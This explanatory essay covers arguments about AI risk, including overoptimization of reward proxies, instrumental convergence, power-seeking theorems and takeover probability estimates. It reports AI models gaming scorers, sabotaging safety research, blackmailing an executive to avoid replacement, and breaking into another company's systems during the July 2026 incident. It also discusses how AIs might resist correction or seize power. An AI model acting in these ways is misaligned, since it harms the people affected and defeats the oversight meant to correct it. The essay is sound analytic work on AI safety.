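| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The robot helps at first because the site has too little revenue and quality, but it does harm after the second row. The final step raises the proxy score by only 1 percent but lowers total value by 12 percent. A weaker optimizer that stopped at 99 percent of the best possible proxy score would have avoided that loss.

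#### When an omission is costly

An attribute can reach its minimum without disaster. If a rule kept diversity and well-being from falling below 5, the robot would stop at the second row, which is the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can end up arbitrarily badly off if two conditions hold. First, any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must be impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns help satisfy the first condition, because each further gain in revenue is worth less compared with the well-being it uses up.

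The model also assumes that attributes compete for the same resources. But they often support one another, as profit and workers' health do while a company still needs its workers. An omission from an AI's goals that does little harm while the AI depends on people may therefore become dangerous as the AI gains other ways to get what it wants.

Like the AI that computes digits of pi, the robot is not hostile to what people value, but it seeks resources that people need for their well-being. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, the same is true of agents with a wide range of final goals.

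#### Updating the goal

One remedy is to make the robot leave unchanged every attribute that its proxy goal omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But this requires a list of everything the robot must not change, and anyone who could write that list could have included much of it in the goal.

Another remedy is to replace the goal from time to time. People would tell the robot to pursue revenue and quality while those matter most, then change its instructions or turn it off when it reached the second row. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such updates can guarantee improvement, as long as the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Without a rule against waste, the robot might destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and in the worst case the only safe choice would be to turn it off immediately.

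Suppose the robot in the table takes ten days to go from each row to the next, and people review its work every week. They will see it approach the second row and can stop it soon afterward. If it takes an hour per row, it will finish long before the first review. Greater speed therefore makes an error more harmful, even if the robot's goal stays the same. Reviews also fail as a safeguard if the robot can prevent people from changing its instructions.

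### Measuring overoptimization

Overoptimization is the loss that comes from pursuing a proxy too hard. The best-known measurement of it is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied reward models. These models are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use them to score a language model's answers during training. Collecting enough human judgments to measure the effect would have been expensive, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons of pairs of answers. They could then optimize answers for a proxy and use the large model's scores as the "true" scores.

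One method they used is best-of-N, in which a language model writes N answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This is the blind search whose bits grow with the logarithm of the number of tries. Gao and colleagues measured how far the selected answers had moved from the model's usual ones by the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, d. In natural logarithms:

d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

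They found that the true score followed a simple curve:

true score = d(a − b·d)

The first term is the gain from optimization, and the second is the growing loss from the proxy's errors. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, it peaks at 2.5 and returns to zero at 5:

| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
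| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred answers. With these numbers, best-of-N would have to search about 200 billion answers to lose all of it. Zero is the average score of the original model's answers, so the curve alone doesn't show a catastrophe. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000, so the last row extends it far beyond the data.

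Larger proxy models and more training data gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, because its answers were better to begin with, but its true score peaked at almost the same d.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself to get higher scores. The true score followed d(a − b·ln d). Reinforcement learning needed a much larger d both to improve the answers and to overoptimize them, so an assessor can't use d to compare how strongly two methods have optimized a proxy.

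### What later studies found

The pattern appears in other methods too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-N, but also shows that relying less on high proxy scores can reduce the loss. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), ordinary best-of-N at first improves accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems and then worsens it as N grows, while a more cautious selection method keeps improving it.

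#### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best achievable result depends on the amount of human feedback. They derived an upper limit for a simplified model in which true scores follow a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the divergence allowed (the same quantity as d²), σ is the spread of true scores, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If p is 1 percent and M is 300,000, the limit is about 4.2σ, and raising K above 8.7 doesn't increase it. Multiplying M by 1,000 would raise the limit to only 5.6σ.

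Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a model with 70 billion parameters as a stand-in for people, where Gao and colleagues had used one with 6 billion. As they had predicted, the best true score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. If the relationship also holds for more capable systems, people will have to give an enormous amount of additional feedback to get the full benefit of an AI that is much better at optimizing.

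#### When large errors are common

Goodhart's law is that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." But random errors alone don't make optimization harmful. Suppose a proxy score is the true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Answers that score 10 points above the mean will then be 5 points better on average, and those that score 20 above will be 10 better. The true value still rises, though only half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues concluded that their falling curves must have some other cause.

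One possible cause is heavy-tailed error, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. Wealth is heavy-tailed, unlike height, since nobody is ten times as tall as average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that when errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high proxy score without becoming more useful, even while staying very close to its original behavior.

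For example, suppose an error gives one answer in 100 million a score of a million. A model that gives such answers once in 10,000 times raises its average score by about 100, although its other answers are no better than before. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is less than 0.001, so developers who limit only the divergence would not prevent this. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, and that value has no upper limit, the true value can grow without limit as developers relax the penalty.

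Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text with a misleadingly high score. If 1 percent of answers had used the best example they found, the average score would have risen by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13. These results are reassuring about those models, but the models were small, and the researchers expect that real errors are not independent of the true value.

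Dependence matters because it can turn a useless proxy into a harmful one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the useless case the weak form of Goodhart's law and the harmful case the strong form. For example, a charity that spends nothing on aid can spend everything on improving its rating. If such charities get the most inflated ratings, a donor who insists on the highest ratings will choose the worst charities.

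*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyzes a proxy whose errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where the true value is lowest. As the required proxy score m rises, the average true value falls toward its minimum of zero. With errors on a convenient scale, the average is roughly 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means lighter tails. At m = 10, it is about 0.01 if b is 3 and 0.0001 if b is 5, compared with 1 without optimization. The true value therefore falls faster with lighter tails in this example, so an assessor can't judge the danger from the tails alone.

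Some of the advice about tails also uses "heavy-tailed" differently. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) recommend best-of-N when scores are light-tailed and more caution when they are heavy-tailed. Their scores can't exceed 1, and by "heavy-tailed" they mean that many answers score close to that maximum. Kwa and colleagues' results are about the distribution of errors rather than scores.

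In most of these experiments, the worst result was a bad answer. Nobody has measured a similar curve for an AI that controls a company or a power grid, where the omitted attributes could include people's lives.

### The goals of current models

Researchers can't read a model's goals directly, so they infer them from what it does when its training or instructions conflict. Much of the experimental evidence comes from 2025 and concerns models that newer ones have since replaced.

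Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a set of selected questions, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the training examples contained the same flawed code but the user said it was for a security class.

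The experiment shows that a narrow fault in training can broadly change a model's behavior. The classroom result suggests that the model learned something like "be the sort of assistant that harms its users" rather than a habit of writing bad code. OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred good examples could reverse the change, which is encouraging if developers notice the problem. Anthropic researchers later reported a similar effect without deliberately harmful examples. A model that learned to cheat on programming tests during training also tried to sabotage safety research in about 12 percent of trials.

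Anthropic also tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In one scenario, an AI that managed email had a goal that conflicted with the company's new plans. It learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. Models told not to do such things still did them, but less often. The scenario left the AI few other ways to protect its goal, so we can't infer from the 96 percent how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

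The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is more realistic evidence, since nobody had designed it as a test of goals. The agents were pursuing a proxy, like the coding agent in Marklund and colleagues' example, because they tried to satisfy the automated scorer instead of solving their tasks as instructed. METR found little evidence that they wanted to harm people, but the break-in still harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test.

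Developers also publish their own alignment assessments. In 2025, Anthropic found little sign that Claude Opus 4 had coherent hidden goals, though it found harmful behavior in extreme scenarios. This is some evidence against the worst kind of divergence, but Anthropic was judging its own product. Also, a model that behaves well partly because it recognizes a test may behave differently elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later that year, remarked in about 13 percent of conversations with an automated tester that it might be being tested.

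### Values learned from human writing

Critics say the alien-goals argument was plausible when people expected engineers to write an AI's goals by hand. But language models, they argue, learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains so many moral judgments that a model can hardly avoid learning them. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people can. If so, developers have much of the detailed description of human values that Muehlhauser and Helm thought was hard to produce.

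There is good evidence for part of this. Models usually understand what a vague request means, object to plans that would hurt someone, and explain why. Even emergent misalignment partly fits the view, since the retrained model behaved like a recognizably human villain, which an alien mind would have no particular reason to do.

Yudkowsky and others reply that they always expected a capable AI to understand human values, but doubt that it would be motivated by them. Both sides can therefore accept the same test results. A model that scores 100 percent on an ethics exam knows the right answers, but a con artist could score just as well. We learn more about what a model wants from how it acts when doing the right thing means giving something up, and those results are mixed. In the July incident, at least one agent refused to join the attack, but most did not.

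Human values may also be less reassuring than they sound, because people's values vary widely and some people have used great power terribly. A model that learned from everyone's writing has learned about tyrants as well as nurses. Developers then train it further to get high scores on tasks such as coding. If cheating raises those scores, this training may weaken what the model learned from human writing. As these tasks make up more of a model's training, its resemblance to human writers becomes weaker evidence about its goals.

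The most plausible estimate is therefore that current models' goals differ moderately from people's, with mostly recognizable values that the pursuit of a high score can sometimes override. An assessor can narrow this down by testing a model in situations where scoring well conflicts with doing the real task, and by varying how much it would gain from cheating. But a model that passes 1,000 independent tests without misbehaving could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If 30,000 copies each make 100 similar decisions a day, that would be up to 9,000 failures a day. The tests also can't include situations that arise only once the copies have enough power to stop people from correcting them.

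## Testing whether danger follows

Digital minds with more optimization power than humanity and very different goals would be harmless if they never wanted anything people need. People have far more power than the squirrels in a city park and want different things, yet the squirrels mostly do well until people want the land for a parking lot. Sotala's conclusion therefore also requires that the minds want the same things people do, such as land, energy or control of the AI itself, and that they gain more by taking them than by paying for them or going without.

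### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AIs with almost any goal would try to survive, acquire resources and improve themselves. Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, and his list also includes keeping one's present goals and developing better technology. For example, an AI that wants to compute digits of pi can compute more with more hardware. It will compute none if someone switches it off, and fewer if someone changes its goal to chess. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to how drivers with different destinations almost all need to stop for fuel. On this view, the danger comes from AIs being indifferent to people rather than malicious.

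In his thesis, Bostrom claims that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

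David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly notes that he could use the money from robbing a bank, but he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that an AI that does seek power may not seek enough to cause a catastrophe. Most people want a salary, but few rob banks and almost nobody tries to rule the world. The argument for danger therefore depends on what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

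Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. But states also hold back because wars are expensive and other states may intervene. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about what an AI would do if it could conquer easily.

#### When caring a little is not enough

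In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modeled an AI that moves resources between regions of the universe. It strips any region it doesn't care about if that lets it achieve more elsewhere. Suppose it does care about a region, but the region's best and worst states differ by at most 10 units of value to it. It will still strip the region once the resources are worth more than 10 units elsewhere. An AI that could get only 8 units from our resources today would leave us alone, but with better technology it might get 12, and it would then strip our region too.

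Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, answers that designers could give the human region a large weight. They could do this in the model, but developers can't set such a weight directly in a neural network. They have to train the network and test what it learned. Thorstad also suggests making an AI estimate how likely people are to consider an act non-catastrophic, and ignore any act whose estimate is below some threshold. This could stop many bad plans, but the estimate would be a proxy, and a strong optimizer might find acts where the estimate is wrong.

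### A theorem about power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a version of instrumental convergence. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal agent collects as much reward as it can. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor γ, which is less than 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

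They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't change it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

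Suppose an agent has to choose between shutdown, a single state it can never leave, and a room with two places, A and B, where it can settle in whichever it prefers. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the reward for shutdown averages 1/2, while the better of A and B averages 2/3. So shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, and A and B each have a POWER of 2/3.

To see which choice is usually best, we can distribute rewards of 1, 2 and 3 among the three states in every possible way. A patient agent cares only about where it ends up:

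| Shutdown | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Room |

The room is the best choice in four of the six cases. The proof for larger environments uses the same symmetry. Whenever a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards of shutdown and A makes the room the best choice. Shutdown therefore can't be best in more than half of the cases, and the room is also best whenever B has the highest reward. If the room had 99 places, it would be the best choice in 99 percent of cases.

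In Pac-Man, a fatal move leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even those unrelated to the game's score.

Turner and colleagues proved this only for optimal agents in finite environments that they can fully observe. The researchers conjecture that patient agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER would disempower anyone else.

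### What the theorem leaves open

What counts as "most reward functions" depends on how the modeler divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has eight states and the room still has two places, the agent prefers Dreamland under 80 percent of the reward assignments. We could therefore make real AIs safe by offering them Dreamland, if the theorem predicts what they will do. But if a sophisticated AI would see that counting sheep in one state is much like counting sheep in another, the number of states is little help in predicting its choice, and we can't infer from shutdown being only one state that the AI will resist it.

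Thorstad also objects to treating all assignments as equally relevant. He could help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. He values only the first, but if we shuffled his values among the four actions, a crime would rank highest in three quarters of the shuffles. This doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing, not from a shuffle. Critics of the simple counting argument about goals have likewise pointed out that an AI doesn't get its goals by shuffling during training.

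#### Random desires

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and still finds less convergence than Bostrom did. In his model, an agent can care about everything that happens, including how it reaches a result, so two routes to the same result can have different values. In any single choice between two actions, random desires are then equally likely to favor either one.

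Over a series of choices, he finds a bias toward keeping one's present desires and toward actions that allow more choices later. He also finds a bias toward leaving less to chance. He doesn't find a general bias toward survival, resources or better technology.

His example of Russian roulette shows why wanting more choices later isn't the same as wanting to survive. An agent can stop safely, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With up to ten rounds, there are eleven possible plans, from playing no rounds to playing all ten, and only one stops immediately. An agent equally likely to adopt any of the plans has a 91 percent chance of playing at least once.

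*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the tendency to keep one's goals, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. But Gallow's result doesn't depend on such a requirement. An agent that compares plans by its present desires will often prefer a plan in which it keeps them, because a future self with other desires may choose things the agent doesn't want now.

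Gallow's random desires include many that nobody would train an AI to have. An agent with random desires is as likely to care about the order in which it reads two emails as about whether a project succeeds. Companies train AIs to fix software, pass tests and make money, and money or hardware helps with many such tasks. Convergence may therefore be stronger among trained goals than among random ones. But developers also train AIs to reject harmful methods, so its strength depends on the training, and we can't prove convergence from rationality alone.

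### Trained agents

No real AI is optimal, but Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a theorem that extends the result to near-optimal agents. In the example with the room, an agent whose average is within 0.1 of the best possible still gets at least 0.57 in the room, compared with at most 0.5 after shutdown.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli argued in 2022 that an agent needn't be close to optimal to tend to seek power, as long as changing a setting, such as its reward function, redirects its behavior. They speculated that advanced reinforcement learning would therefore produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function. Thorstad replies that this speculation goes well beyond what they proved and needs its own argument.

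Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár went further in 2023 by considering only goals that fit an agent's training. Suppose training has settled how much an agent values every state it has visited, and the agent must now choose between shutdown and a room with four places, all of them new to it. If its values for these five states are arbitrary, it will avoid shutdown 80 percent of the time. This argument partly answers the objection about the old lady because it leaves the values fixed by training unchanged. But it assumes that training reveals little about the agent's values in new situations, and a model that has learned from human writing may apply familiar values there.

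Thorstad thinks broad training makes such failures less likely. One simple agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. A language model, however, can explain why that is a mistake. He also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up cancer research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

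But a model that knows the right answer may not act on it while pursuing a score. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were much more capable than the one that collected keys, yet they broke into another company's systems to satisfy an automated scorer. The incident supports the claim that capable AIs can seek access at other people's expense. It doesn't support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because the agents did not try to take over the world.

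### Trade and law

Digital minds and people can want the same things without fighting over them. In a 2009 blog post, Hanson argued that we should care less about whether robots share our values than about whether they obey laws that we and they can both accept. He compared living among very capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree may have few skills to offer and dislike the local customs, but can still live well if people there respect property rights.

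The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed in 2024 that AIs should have the right to own property, make contracts and sue. They think that without such rights, people and AIs might be in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1.

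If trade raises the value of peace to 6, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But an AI can't count on those gains if its owner may take whatever it earns, so Salib and Goldstein want to give it rights that courts will enforce. Both sides also have to trust each other, since a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

#### Very unequal parties

Trade is a weaker reason for peace when one side can easily win. A simple estimate of what conquest is worth to digital minds is:

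value of conquest = chance of winning × gain − chance of losing × loss − cost of fighting

Suppose peaceful trade with people is worth 10 to the minds:

| Situation | Chance of winning | Gain | Loss if defeated | Cost of fighting | Value of conquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar strength | 50% | 100 | 100 | 20 | −20 |
| Very unequal | 99% | 100 | 100 | 1 | 97 |
| Very unequal, people own little | 99% | 0.5 | 100 | 1 | −1.5 |

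With these numbers, minds about as strong as humanity do better by trading, while much stronger ones do better by attacking. In the last row, people are safe because they have hardly anything worth taking. Having so little would not protect people if the minds wanted to remove them as a threat or needed their land.

An AI that is better than people at everything could still gain by trading with them, as economists might point out, but it might gain more by taking their resources. The principle of comparative advantage only implies that trade can leave both sides better off than no trade. Suppose an AI can make 100 parts or write 100 reports an hour, while a person can make two parts or write one report. The person makes two parts in an hour and trades them for 1.5 reports, which would have taken an hour and a half to write. That saves the person half an hour. The AI spends 54 seconds writing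 the reports instead of 72 making the parts, so it saves 18 seconds. But if the land and energy that support the person for an hour could run the AI for more than 18 seconds, the AI would gain more by taking them.

Hanson had a different reason to expect peace between unequal parties. Digital minds would need laws to settle disputes among themselves, and if the same laws protected people, robbing people might weaken the minds' own protection. This is plausible if there are many minds of similar strength, each with reason to fear becoming the next victim. It is less plausible if the minds can easily tell people from digital minds and write separate rules for people. European settlers, for example, enforced contracts with one another while taking land from native peoples.

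Property rights might prevent conflict while humans and digital minds are about equally strong, but they would also let digital minds save and invest, which could end that equality. An assessor who expects law to protect people should therefore ask what would keep digital minds obeying the law once they no longer gained much from trade.

### Bounded services

A mind with no long-range goals may have little reason to seek power. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each doing a particular job with limited time and resources. One might design a bridge and another check the design, while people decide what to build. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including developing new services, without any of them having long-range goals.

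A time limit does weaken the incentive to gain resources. Suppose an agent wants to finish as much work as possible and can spend ten hours acquiring a second computer, after which it works twice as fast. With H hours in total, it does H hours' worth of work if it starts immediately and 2 × (H − 10) if it gets the computer first:

| Time available | Work without the second computer | Work with it |
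|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 8 | 0 |
| 20 hours | 20 | 20 |
| 24 hours | 24 | 28 |
| 30 days | 720 | 1,420 |

Getting the computer wastes an agent's time if its task lasts eight hours, but almost doubles what the agent can do if the task lasts 30 days. The same goal can therefore become more dangerous when a company gives an agent a longer task.

By 2026, companies were running large numbers of agents for hours or days. Many resembled Drexler's services, since each had an assigned task and a computing budget. The agents in the July incident also had assigned tasks and budgets, but their message board let them start projects that outlasted any one agent. A time limit on each service is therefore less effective if services can leave work for their successors.

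Developers could limit what services remember and whom they can contact. But an agent that works for a month without supervision saves its owner more labor than one that needs new instructions every hour. Drexler may be right that we could get most of the benefits of AI without long-range agents, but companies also have to be willing to do without them.

### Balances between digital minds

Rival digital minds might prevent one another from taking over. Suppose three coalitions have 40, 35 and 25 units of power. The strongest can't defeat the other two together, since they have 60. If a breakthrough doubles its power to 80, it can defeat them both. Sotala warned about such upsets. Because they are possible, a period of stability is not enough to show that the danger has passed.

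Even a small yearly risk adds up over decades. A balance of power with a 2 percent chance of breaking each year has a 64 percent chance of breaking within 50 years. At 0.2 percent a year, the chance is about 10 percent. A break wouldn't necessarily be a catastrophe, since the winner might treat people well or the other coalitions might recover.

A balance also doesn't protect people unless some of the minds want to protect them, or lose something when others harm them. Two companies competing for a river's water can each stop the other from taking it all and still leave none for the farmers downstream. The minds might also agree to divide what people own. In the July incident, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol worked with copies of another OpenAI model, which is some evidence that different models can cooperate. It is weaker evidence about rivals, because both models came from the same company.

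### Multiplying the premises

To combine these considerations, suppose an assessor gives an 80 percent probability to each of three claims, which resemble the premises in Danaher's essay for IEET:

1. Digital minds will gain more optimization power than humanity.
2. They will have very different goals.
3. Nothing will prevent a catastrophe.

If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent, because it depends on how the claims are correlated, as it did with Danaher's premises.

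A common cause can raise the chance that all three claims are true. Suppose AI companies are equally likely to be careless or careful, and each claim has a 95 percent chance of being true if they are careless and a 65 percent chance if they are careful. Each claim still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the chance that all three are true is 86 percent in the careless case and 27 percent in the careful one, which averages to 57 percent.

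Dependence between the claims can also lower their combined probability. Suppose people are less willing to give power to AIs whose goals look bad, so minds with very different goals become more powerful than humanity only 75 percent of the time, while those with goals like ours always do. The first two claims still have an 80 percent chance each, but both are true only 60 percent of the time. If the third claim is 80 percent likely in those cases, all three are true 48 percent of the time.

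The figure for the third claim also needs support. Suppose trade and law have a 20 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe, short time limits have a 10 percent chance, and a balance between rivals has a 10 percent chance. If these are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65 percent, which lowers the final result from 51 percent to about 41. But they may not be independent, because a very large gap in power could both make trade worthless and end the balance. If the other two protections worked only in cases where trade and law already did, the chance that all three fail would be 80 percent.

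#### Carlsmith's estimate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in a 2021 report on power-seeking AI. It is now mainly of historical interest. He considered what would happen by 2070, and each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents that can plan | 65% |
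| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This leads to the full disempowerment of humanity | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. Because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, Carlsmith could multiply them without assuming the premises were independent. Most of the difference between his result and the 51 percent in the example comes from the two premises he put at 40 percent. Raising both to 80 percent would bring his product to about 21 percent.

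Carlsmith revised his estimate in 2022 to more than 10 percent. Reviewers who assessed the same premises gave overall probabilities from far below 1 percent to over 75 percent, so the method doesn't remove disagreement, though it can show which premise people disagree about.

If we update the original figure for recent progress by raising the probability of the first premise to 95 percent and the second to 100, and leave the others unchanged, the product is about 9 percent. But if powerful agents arrive decades earlier than he expected, people will have had less time to learn how to align them, so the probability of the third premise should probably rise too.

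Breaking an argument into more steps can also produce a misleadingly low number. Ten independent premises at 80 percent each give about 11 percent, and an assessor who forgets that later premises assume the earlier ones are true may rate the later ones too low. The product also covers only one route to disaster, so Carlsmith's total would not count an AI that killed millions of people in a failed takeover.

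### Common errors

An assessor should watch for several mistakes when choosing the numbers:

- Counting intelligence as power. High test scores alone can't justify an 80 percent chance that a model will overpower humanity.
- Assuming that any difference in goals means conflict. Thorstad points out that an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea has a misaligned goal. People might have to put up with a lot of recommendations for green tea, but they would not need to fight the AI for their survival.
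- Treating "more likely" as "likely". Gallow notes that people asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they aren't at all likely to choose either. A bias toward seeking power could similarly be real but small.
- Treating "not yet" as "never". An agent that has never tried to get extra hardware may have had only eight-hour tasks, for which the hardware would have been useless. To predict what it would do with a month, an assessor has to test it on tasks long enough for the extra hardware to pay off.
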